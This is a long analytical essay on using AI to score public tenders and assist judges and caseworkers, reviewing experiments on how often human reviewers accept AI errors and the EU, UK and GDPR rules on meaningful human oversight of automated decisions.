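Bribery gives the Chinese authorities a serious reason to want less human discretion. In one tender for a lighting project in Zhejiang province, 26 companies competed, and the winner scored far above the average without any obvious technical advantage. A monitoring system helped expose the case, and investigators found that someone had interfered with the evaluation and that 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in payoffs was involved. A panel of five experts is a safeguard against a bad AI score, but the experts themselves can be corrupt.

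In Zhejiang, software checked the scores that people had given to bids. This is easier than scoring, because the software only has to flag a score that is oddly far from the others, not identify the best bid. A false alarm takes some of an investigator's time but does not lose a bidder the contract. Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University quoted by unwire.hk, cautions that incomplete data or model errors can still mislead, so investigators must establish why a score was abnormal and collect evidence.

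Eight Chinese agencies issued a directive on 10 February 2026 that describes 20 uses of AI in tendering. A first group of provinces and cities is due to have them running before 2027 begins, and the rest of the country has one more year. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu, 2026) quotes a commission spokesperson who described the aim as a shift to "AI-led review with human assistance". AI tools would also supervise the decisions of review committees, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* (2026). In most other countries, official language describes review led by humans with AI assistance.

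Elsewhere, evaluators may be using AI informally. *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's commentary on US federal purchasing, describes the risk that officials use chatbots without authorisation to summarise proposals, list strengths and weaknesses, and write up the panel's agreed findings. Official trials can also lead to disputes. National Law Review reports that a US Army analyst tested an AI platform on the proposals in a live competition. A later section covers the lawsuit that followed.

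AI-drafted consensus reports deserve more attention because they can hide useful disagreements between evaluators. Suppose one evaluator gives Bid B's service plan an 8, and another gives it a 4 after reading the annex on public holidays. The gap gives the chair a reason to ask what the second evaluator saw. A chatbot asked to merge their notes may write a fluent paragraph that supports a 6, which removes that reason.

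### AI scores compared with expert scores

Scoring research grants resembles scoring the quality part of a tender, and researchers have compared AI with human reviewers of grant applications in detail. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues had six language models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

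The best model was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model small enough to run inside the funder's secure computer system. It scored each application ten times, with slightly different instructions each time, and the researchers averaged the scores.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AI with the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| AI with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
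| AI with one member of the final panel | 0.14 |
| One panel member with another | 0.38 |

The AI agreed with a human reviewer almost as well as another human reviewer did, but the human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.24). If their errors are independent, even a perfect judge of the applications would reach a correlation of only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with any one of them.

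The AI looks much worse than the panel, but the comparison is not quite fair. Panel members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement with one another comes from having read the same reviews. The AI saw none of the reviews and only two sections of each application. Gemma 3 27B is also well behind the best current models, which might do better.

Thelwall and colleagues calculate from the correlations that a funder using the AI's scores to choose the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weak support for letting AI settle a close contest, and contract awards worth disputing are often close.

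The AI's scores were also higher than the reviewers' and much closer together. In one of the four funding rounds, the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 0.29 for the AI's. Grant funders can rescale the scores, since they mainly need to rank the applications. Closely bunched scores do more harm in a tender, because the buyer adds the quality score to a price score that a formula has spread widely.

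In the invented waste tender, if the AI ranked the service plans correctly but gave them 7.3 and 6.7 instead of 8 and 6, Bid A's total would be 6.95 and Bid B's 7.15. The cheaper, worse bid would win, though no individual score would be badly wrong. The service plan would still officially count for 50%, but the bunched scores would give price more influence than the city's published weighting implied. The AI's higher average causes a separate problem if people score some bids and AI scores others, because the firms that the AI scored get an advantage.

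A language model can give the same text a different score each time, so the researchers averaged ten scores. Going from five runs to ten improved the correlation only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.26, so a few runs may be enough. But an evaluator who runs the model once gets only one of the scores it might have given, and one who can rerun it without leaving a record can stop at a score they like. A buyer could prevent this by fixing the model, the instructions and the number of runs before opening the bids.

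Giving the model more to read did not help in an earlier test. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from the 1990s. Gemma 3 27B matched the experts best, at 0.33, when it saw only titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report 0.24 for the same model with the full text. With so few proposals, the difference could be chance. If it is real, it is a problem for evaluating tenders, where the damaging detail is often far into the document. Neither study can show whether the order in which a model reads competing bids affects their scores, because the models scored each application separately.

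Models may also be better at praise than at criticism. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), Thorne, James and colleagues asked people to judge individual comments from human reviewers and AI systems. The more positive an AI comment was, the more people agreed with it, a tendency that was much weaker for human comments. They conclude that the models were better at generating positive claims than at finding genuine weaknesses. But the AI picked up detailed compliance points that human reviewers had passed over. The study used only six proposals, but its findings fit the division between checking rules and judging quality.

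Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores could replace one of several reviewers, provide a second opinion or identify the weakest applications early. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, already uses AI for this early screening, and people quickly review the applications it marks for rejection. This check, which is missing in Changzhou, lets people catch mistaken rejections that would otherwise be final.

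### Bids written with AI

Bidders use the same tools. In October 2025 Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on a contract whose winner had declared that it used ChatGPT in preparing its bid. The third-ranked firm argued that the bid was unreliable and that the evaluation panel had scored it too high, because the AI had generated performance levels the winner could not guarantee.

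The court rejected the challenge in judgment no. 8092. Bird & Bird's *AI in tenders*, a law firm's summary, explains that the panel based its score on several aspects of the bid, not only on the AI's calculations, and gave a competitor that had not planned to use AI a higher score on one key criterion. The court would interfere only if the assessment was manifestly illogical. Anyone who claims that a promise is technically impossible has to prove it with specific, verifiable evidence. In the waste tender, for instance, a rival would have to show that 12 lorries cannot cover the promised routes in a working day, not just that a chatbot wrote the promise.

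The UK Government's *PPN 017*, a policy note for public buyers, allows suppliers to use AI to write bids and buyers to ask them to disclose it. The note compares AI to a hired bid writer, which is sensible because buyers don't expect a supplier's managers to write the whole bid themselves. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that the note gives little guidance on using AI to evaluate bids, and it recommends caution, particularly for written quality answers.

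Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer expect AI to bring more bids and more similar ones, because competitors will give the same tender documents to the same kind of tool. The extra volume will tempt buyers to automate the scoring, which the lawyers advise against without legal support and strong internal expertise. If five service plans read almost alike, the evaluator has to find the few differences that matter, and a model that gives most bids similar scores is poorly suited to that. Bidders may also start writing for the AI that will score them.

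Similar bids will also make collusion harder to recognise. Hefei's system checks bids for signs that supposed competitors prepared them together, and in one sewer project it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors. Honest firms that used the same chatbot could well produce matching passages, but they are unlikely to make the same 44 typing errors.

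## How often do human reviewers accept AI errors?

Unlike adoption rates such as Hefei's, experiments can show how often reviewers accept AI errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how many of them the reviewers accept. In the studies below that allow such a count, reviewers accepted between about a fifth and two-thirds of the AI's errors, depending on the task and the kind of error. They also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

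### How to measure reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. A study has to count both, because a reviewer who approves everything never under-relies and a reviewer who ignores the AI never over-relies. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call the two failures undercorrection and overcorrection, and calculate each as a share:

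undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

overcorrection = correct outputs changed ÷ all correct outputs

These shares don't show whether the AI caused the mistakes, because people also make mistakes without it. Suppose 30% of evaluators miss the public-holiday annex in the waste bid after reading an AI summary that omits it. If 25% of evaluators who read the bid without AI also miss it, the summary accounts for only five percentage points. The most informative experiments therefore compare people who get no advice, correct advice and wrong advice.

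Those three results also determine whether a tool helps overall. If the AI is right a share p of the time, people reach accuracy c when it is right, and they reach accuracy w when it is wrong, then:

accuracy with AI = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Suppose evaluators are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. An AI that is right 80% of the time raises their accuracy to 78%, one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 66%, and one that is right two-thirds of the time leaves it at 70%. A supplier's accuracy figure gives only how often the AI is right, so a court or purchasing office cannot work out from it whether its staff will do better with the tool.

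*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's tendency to follow a score as depending partly on how the experiment is designed. For example, a judge who sees a score in every second case during a trial may treat it differently from one who sees a score in every case for years.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, come closest to running the three-way comparison on people who do the work for a living. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people on low incomes apply for public benefits, including SNAP (formerly food stamps). The caseworkers don't decide claims, but clients rely on what they say about the rules.

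The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions based on common errors in real SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An elderly client can, but a younger client without a disability cannot. Each caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers scripted the suggestions so they could set how many were wrong.

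| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot raised caseworkers' average accuracy, because the questions were hard and caseworkers got only half of them right alone. But on the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly alone, only about 25 would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion. This is strong evidence of over-reliance, because most of these people could have found the answer without help.

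The caseworkers also relied too little on the chatbot. Their scores rose with its accuracy up to about 80% and then increasingly lagged behind it. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group. They would have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers did not fully trust the chatbot and could not judge its quality.

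Over-reliance and under-reliance probably have the same cause. On an unfamiliar question, a caseworker has little basis for telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and so accepts some wrong suggestions and rejects some correct ones. If so, a warning to trust the AI less would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The test was harder than normal work in one respect, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, which they could have used in the office to look up the rule. More than a third of the caseworkers also failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis because distraction is part of the job, and the results were similar without them.

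The experiment is still relevant to real tools. A chatbot that the technology company Nava built for these caseworkers answered 76% to 82% of the questions in each test correctly, so roughly one suggestion in five would have been wrong. Staff also used the chatbot less as a 14-week pilot went on, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. A one-off test cannot detect this form of under-reliance.

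### When reviewers can look things up

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether these errors disappear when people have time and sources. They ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants had the specialist knowledge to answer it. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

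In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by copying the model's answers.

The model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions, which gives 192 cases in which to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Counting only those 40, they detected the error about a fifth of the time.

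The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already done a shorter version of the task conscientiously. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. One group also received an AI-written list of points to check, which did not improve its results. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, again no better than the model alone.

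After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what we already believe. They suspect that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people surer of its conclusion. The same could happen to a judge reviewing a draft which holds that a contractor's notice came too late. The judge might check three dates in the draft, find them correct and become more certain of the result, although the mistake lies in a clause the draft omits.

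Another ten people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to prove much, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But if the pattern is real, advice that is right three-quarters of the time pulls both good and bad reviewers towards 75%. That would serve the parties badly in arbitration, where they pay for someone better than average.

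These participants were not lawyers, and someone who knows contract law might see at once that an answer is wrong. Both models are also now several generations old. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained in tasks that involved creating content. But when the people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both.

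A reviewer helps most when they know something the model doesn't. For example, a judge may have watched a site manager give evidence, or an evaluator may have managed a waste contract. An official who knows the case only through the AI's summary lacks this kind of knowledge.

### Which errors get through

Beck and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 people in the US recruited through an online platform. The task was much like filling in the grid of prices and dates for a tender. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to accept or reject the figure. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had again written the "AI" figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same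 task.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the definitions shown on the screen | 31% |

Anyone who compares two numbers can see the first two kinds of error. To see the third, a reviewer has to understand what the number is supposed to measure, and 69% of reviewers accepted it. In a tender, most evaluators would notice that the AI had copied a price wrongly, but many might not notice that the price excluded something the buyer's definition includes.

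The same lack of knowledge caused under-reliance. The AI's figure for one company was correct, but participants could tell only if they knew that emissions from purchased electricity can be reported in two ways. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so they did not slow down as people tend to when they are suspicious. Logging how long staff spend on each item would therefore not help identify the errors they had missed.

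This experiment had no group working without AI, so it measures how often people let errors pass but not how many errors the AI added. Participants were also paid by the task and had no professional reputation at stake.

### Judges with an AI assistant

The best evidence on working judges comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and tested it with 1,559 trial judges in 118 district courts. They randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One got the assistant with training on using it for judicial work, another got the assistant with a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

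Judges with the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those with the general course, and courts with more of these judges resolved more cases. The estimated gain for the median court was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The judges mostly used the assistant for legal research and help with writing. The training shifted them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely and answers are harder to check.

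Mehmood and colleagues found little sign that the judges' higher speed came from accepting the AI's mistakes. The rate of appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judgments rose slightly, if at all, as rated by a language model whose ratings the team had checked against experts.

The trial is good evidence that an AI assistant can speed up courts without an obvious collapse in standards, but neither appeals nor ratings of written quality count the errors that judges accepted. A party appeals only if they notice a mistake, think it matters and can afford to fight it, and someone who lost because a summary left out their best document may never find out. A rating of written quality does not show whether the facts in the judgment match the case file.

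### Judges and risk scores

There is more research on judges and older software that calculates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. US judges use these risk scores when deciding bail and sometimes sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the scores have had at most a modest effect on decisions, with no sign of over-reliance.

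The strongest study they cite is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a US bail tool that scores defendants on nine factors. It covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. They were as likely as other judges to release people who reoffended, and as likely to be harsh with people who did not.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that its effect on judges declined over time. If people simply grew lazier with a familiar tool, its effect should have increased. Both of these studies, and one of bail judges by Angelova and others, found that judges often overrode the recommendations.

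Frequent overrides are weaker evidence against over-reliance than they seem, because a judge could reject 30% of a tool's recommendations and still accept most of its mistakes among the other 70%. The trial's finding that judges' error rates did not noticeably worsen with the tool is more convincing. A separate analysis by Ben-Michael and others found that the tool was harsher than judges deciding alone and made more mistakes, so deferring to it should have noticeably raised judges' error rates.

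That also makes it hard to call the overrides under-reliance, because ignoring a bad tool is sensible. But an override improves a decision only if the judge's extra information is relevant. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the tool to give Black defendants longer sentences. In the study by Angelova and others, a minority of the 62 judges beat the algorithm. Those judges were much less likely to release defendants when the case had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm had not seen. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

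### Does a draft with reasons work like a score?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that their findings should calm fears in legal circles that AI causes automation bias. That is a fair reading for risk scores. But they excluded research on tools that retrieve or write legal documents, and there are good reasons to doubt that judges would treat a draft judgment the way they treat a risk score.

A risk score adds one number to a file that the judge still has to read, whereas a summary replaces part of the file, so the judge may never see the evidence that would justify an override. Ignoring a score also takes no extra work, because the judge was going to make the bail decision anyway, but a judge who rejects a draft judgment has to write another one.

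A draft also includes arguments for its result. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and others (2024) in which researchers assigned an AI an answer to argue for, which could be wrong. The more capable the AI, the more often evaluators agreed with it and the less accurate they became. Real tools argue for the answer they calculate to be right, so the danger is smaller in practice, but a persuasive argument can still be wrong.

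*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. All of them failed the written judgment. GPT-4.1 got the best mark, 37 out of 100, with what the examiners called "cardinal errors" of legal logic. The examiners feared that the models' "deceptive fluency" could lead inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed arguments, though they did not test this. The best current models would do much better on the exam, but their remaining errors will be in more convincing prose.

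Reasons can also help the reviewer. A judge can check the claims in a draft judgment against the file and against one another, but a bail score of 4 contains nothing to check. Most of the participants who caught GPT-3.5's errors did so by making such comparisons. A draft may therefore make some errors easier to find, such as a wrong date, but not a one-sided selection of the evidence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards an initial figure, among the biases that controlled experiments have found in professional judges. They also cite a study by Bushway and others (2012) that used people's arithmetic mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines. It found effects consistent with anchoring, so the wrong numbers seem to have influenced real sentences. Numbers may influence sentences more than bail decisions because a bail decision is a choice between a few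 familiar options, whereas a sentence or an award of damages can fall anywhere on a long scale. If so, the first figure could matter a great deal when AI is used to calculate damages, the use that most arbitration practitioners approve of.

### Are experts less easily misled?

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have no stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined whether this explains why the results conflict. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. All four involved experts doing tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who earn more by finishing quickly. When experts did realistic tasks and still showed the bias, it was much weaker.

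This is encouraging for judges and evaluators, but it comes from comparing a dozen or so different studies, not from a direct test. The experts and crowdworkers differed in knowledge, motivation and the kind of task they did, and any of these could explain the result. The survey's tallies also don't quite add up.

Ziadeh and Knoche put most weight on motivation, but some of the experiments above cast doubt on that. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. Recchia and colleagues paid their second wave of freelancers an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer, and those freelancers still became more confident in wrong answers. A bonus is a weak substitute for a judge's sense of duty or fear of a successful appeal. Even so, knowledge seems the more likely explanation, because it also accounts for why reviewers in the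 emissions experiment caught obvious errors and missed technical ones.

The Los Angeles caseworkers had an average of four years' experience, yet wrong suggestions misled them badly. However, they said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they dealt with from day to day. Judges and arbitrators also often face subjects that are new to them, such as roof engineering in the hospital dispute, so their expertise may protect them much less from errors about the facts than from errors about the law.

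### What changes the rate

Workload usually makes over-reliance worse. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI as the number of variables in a decision grows. Tired reviewers searching text or images tend to look only at the parts that the AI has highlighted. But overloaded users can instead stop using a complicated tool. According to research that Beck and colleagues cite, time pressure also strengthens anchoring. The Los Angeles trial of the debt-case tool gave reviewers more time than the court's attorneys have, so it could understate how often the attorneys would accept the tool's mistakes.

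Beck and colleagues found that participants accepted more AI errors when rejecting a figure took more effort. Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

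Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in debt cases a missed defect does more harm than a false alarm. Reviewers who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject will miss more defects, even if their overall accuracy looks the same.

Trust in AI mattered more in this experiment than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. When institutions let volunteers try out a new tool, those volunteers are likely to be the people who like AI most and check it least.

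People may also trust a tool more if they helped produce its output. Ziadeh and Knoche describe "customisation bias", in which users who can adjust a system believe that its results reflect their own knowledge. An arbitrator who comments on an AI's analysis and then receives a draft award based on those comments could easily feel that the draft is their own work.

A model's apparent confidence is a poor guide to how far to trust it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law, many of which depended on a recent change to the statute. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence on 19 problems, Perplexity on nine and ChatGPT on four. Meta AI rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

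The effect of the tool's error rate is less clear. Beck and colleagues tested whether people check a tool more carefully after seeing it fail early. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no effect on how people reviewed the next seven. Earlier research that they cite found that people lose trust in an algorithm after they see it err, even when it is still more accurate than a person. A similar loss of trust may explain why the Virginia tool's influence declined over several years.

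The parties care about the rate of errors in the final decision, which is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers accept. If a tool gets 20 facts in 100 wrong and watchful reviewers accept 30% of those errors, six wrong facts remain. If a better tool gets two facts in 100 wrong and complacent reviewers accept 80% of those errors, an average of 1.6 remain. Decisions can therefore become more accurate while reviewers become less vigilant, even to the point where the reviewers contribute almost nothing.

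Professionals who use these tools usually lack the figures for such a calculation. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that courts tell lawyers to review AI output carefully without any evidence of how often the tools fail, how serious the failures are or how easy they are to detect. The rules prescribe training and checklists instead of supplying that evidence. Williams counts more than 1,500 court cases involving hallucinations. These show that lawyers accept AI errors, but we can't calculate how often because nobody knows how many errors lawyers have caught before filing.

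There is only thin evidence that people check a decision more carefully when they have to justify it. The second wave of freelancers had to write down their reasoning for every answer, and they still grew more confident in the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues changed several other things between the two waves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing down reasons. The result does fit with how easily a reviewer can borrow the reasons the AI has already given.

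Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions could backfire if the requirement applies to only one choice. Beck and colleagues note that when one answer brings extra work, such as a written explanation, people learn to prefer the other. If evaluators of tenders must give a written reason only when they change the AI's score, they will change fewer scores.

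## What makes a human review more than a signature?

France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing decisions that assess someone's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now restricts any decision about a person that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might try to escape this rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result, so EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a "token review" does not count as human involvement.

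### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

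In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated number, and software alone had produced this one. As evidence that the effects were serious, they relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

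On this reasoning, a bank employee who looks at the application but follows nearly every low score does not turn the score into a human decision. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

According to a 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog, the difficult step was classifying the score as a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the result might have been different. Almeida distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines one. After SCHUFA, the same output can do either, depending on how people usually use it.

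It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to courts and procurement. The GDPR protects individuals, so the companies in the waste tender cannot rely on it. The CJEU's ruling also concerned a score that rates a person and that one organisation passes to another. A summary of an asylum interview does not rate the applicant, and a court that runs its own tool cannot say that someone else holds the explanation for the tool's output. A judge could still extend the ruling to an official who adopts whatever the summary suggests, but would need new reasons.

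In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions that breached Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case concerned software that suspended or removed drivers between 2020 and 2022. Uber said it would appeal and that its current policies include human reviews, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

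### The UK test

The UK now allows more automated decisions than the EU, but its legislation has a more explicit test of human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they inform the person and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

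Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March, a reviewer should assess the result while they can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot-checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. Someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not count as a reviewer.

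The reviewer also has to act before the decision takes effect. In England's online money claims, a judge looks at the algorithm's instalment plan only if a party objects. Under the ICO's approach, that judge is a safeguard against an automated decision and has no part in making it.

The ICO gives an easy example of meaningful involvement, in which an HR manager reviews an employee's clocking-in records and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness. It is harder to classify an official who has full authority and good training but has read only an AI summary of a long interview. The official passes the test if the "data behind the decision" means the summary, but fails if it means the transcript. The draft doesn't settle this question, which matters for most tools in this field.

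The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Many organisations would probably fail the test. The ICO looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

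### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

Unlike the GDPR, which regulates individual decisions, the EU's AI Act regulates the tool. Under Article 14, suppliers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

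Few statutes name a psychological bias, but knowing about bias in the abstract may not be enough to correct it, according to research on judges cited in *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). Neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

The European Union (2024) lists the high-risk uses in an annex to the Act. For courts, it covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts or the law, or apply the law to a particular case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, also count. Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The table shows how the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic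 processes* would classify some typical tools.

| What the tool does | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasons | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Picks precedents to suit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Only extracts and groups facts in repetitive cases | Could be exempt |
| Points out facts that the judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt |
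| Builds a chronology from the evidence and searches it | Not covered |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |

The Commission's treatment of chronologies is hard to justify. It reasons that a chronology tool organises evidence without evaluating it, but choosing which events to include is already a judgement about relevance. A chronology that omits the one unhelpful site diary could affect the hospital dispute more than a clumsy draft. The Commission partly deals with this by treating connected tools as one system, so a chronology tool that feeds a judgment-drafting tool would be high-risk. A product like the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which analyses the issues and drafts the award, would almost certainly be high-risk if an EU arbitration body used it.

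The list is exhaustive and does not include tender evaluation. Articles 14 and 26 therefore apply to a tool that drafts judgments in €500 disputes but not to one that scores bids for a €100 million waste contract. They may apply when the bidders are individuals, as when a city uses AI to rank freelance interpreters, because the list covers tools that select people for work.

These classifications are provisional. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and they will not be binding even in final form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

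The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in the table, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Datalawgy's newsletter *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

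### Authority, competence, time and access

Institutions can easily give reviewers the authority to overrule AI, but they can also easily make that authority meaningless. In Changzhou, the evaluation committee can overrule the system without changing who wins. Reviewers may also have real authority but find it tiresome to use. For example, Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures because they had to type in a replacement. The main drawback of real authority is that some overrides will be bad, as when Virginia judges gave Black defendants longer sentences. Institutions that grant it therefore have to check how reviewers use it.

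The ICO and the AI Act both emphasise that reviewers should understand the system, but the experiments suggest that understanding the subject matters even more. Most reviewers in the emissions study missed figures that broke an accounting definition, and a course on how language models work would probably not have helped them. People who know enough to catch technical errors are usually those who could do the work without AI, so checking takes up the time of the most expensive staff. The EU has also relaxed its general training rule. Under the 2026 amendments, organisations only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

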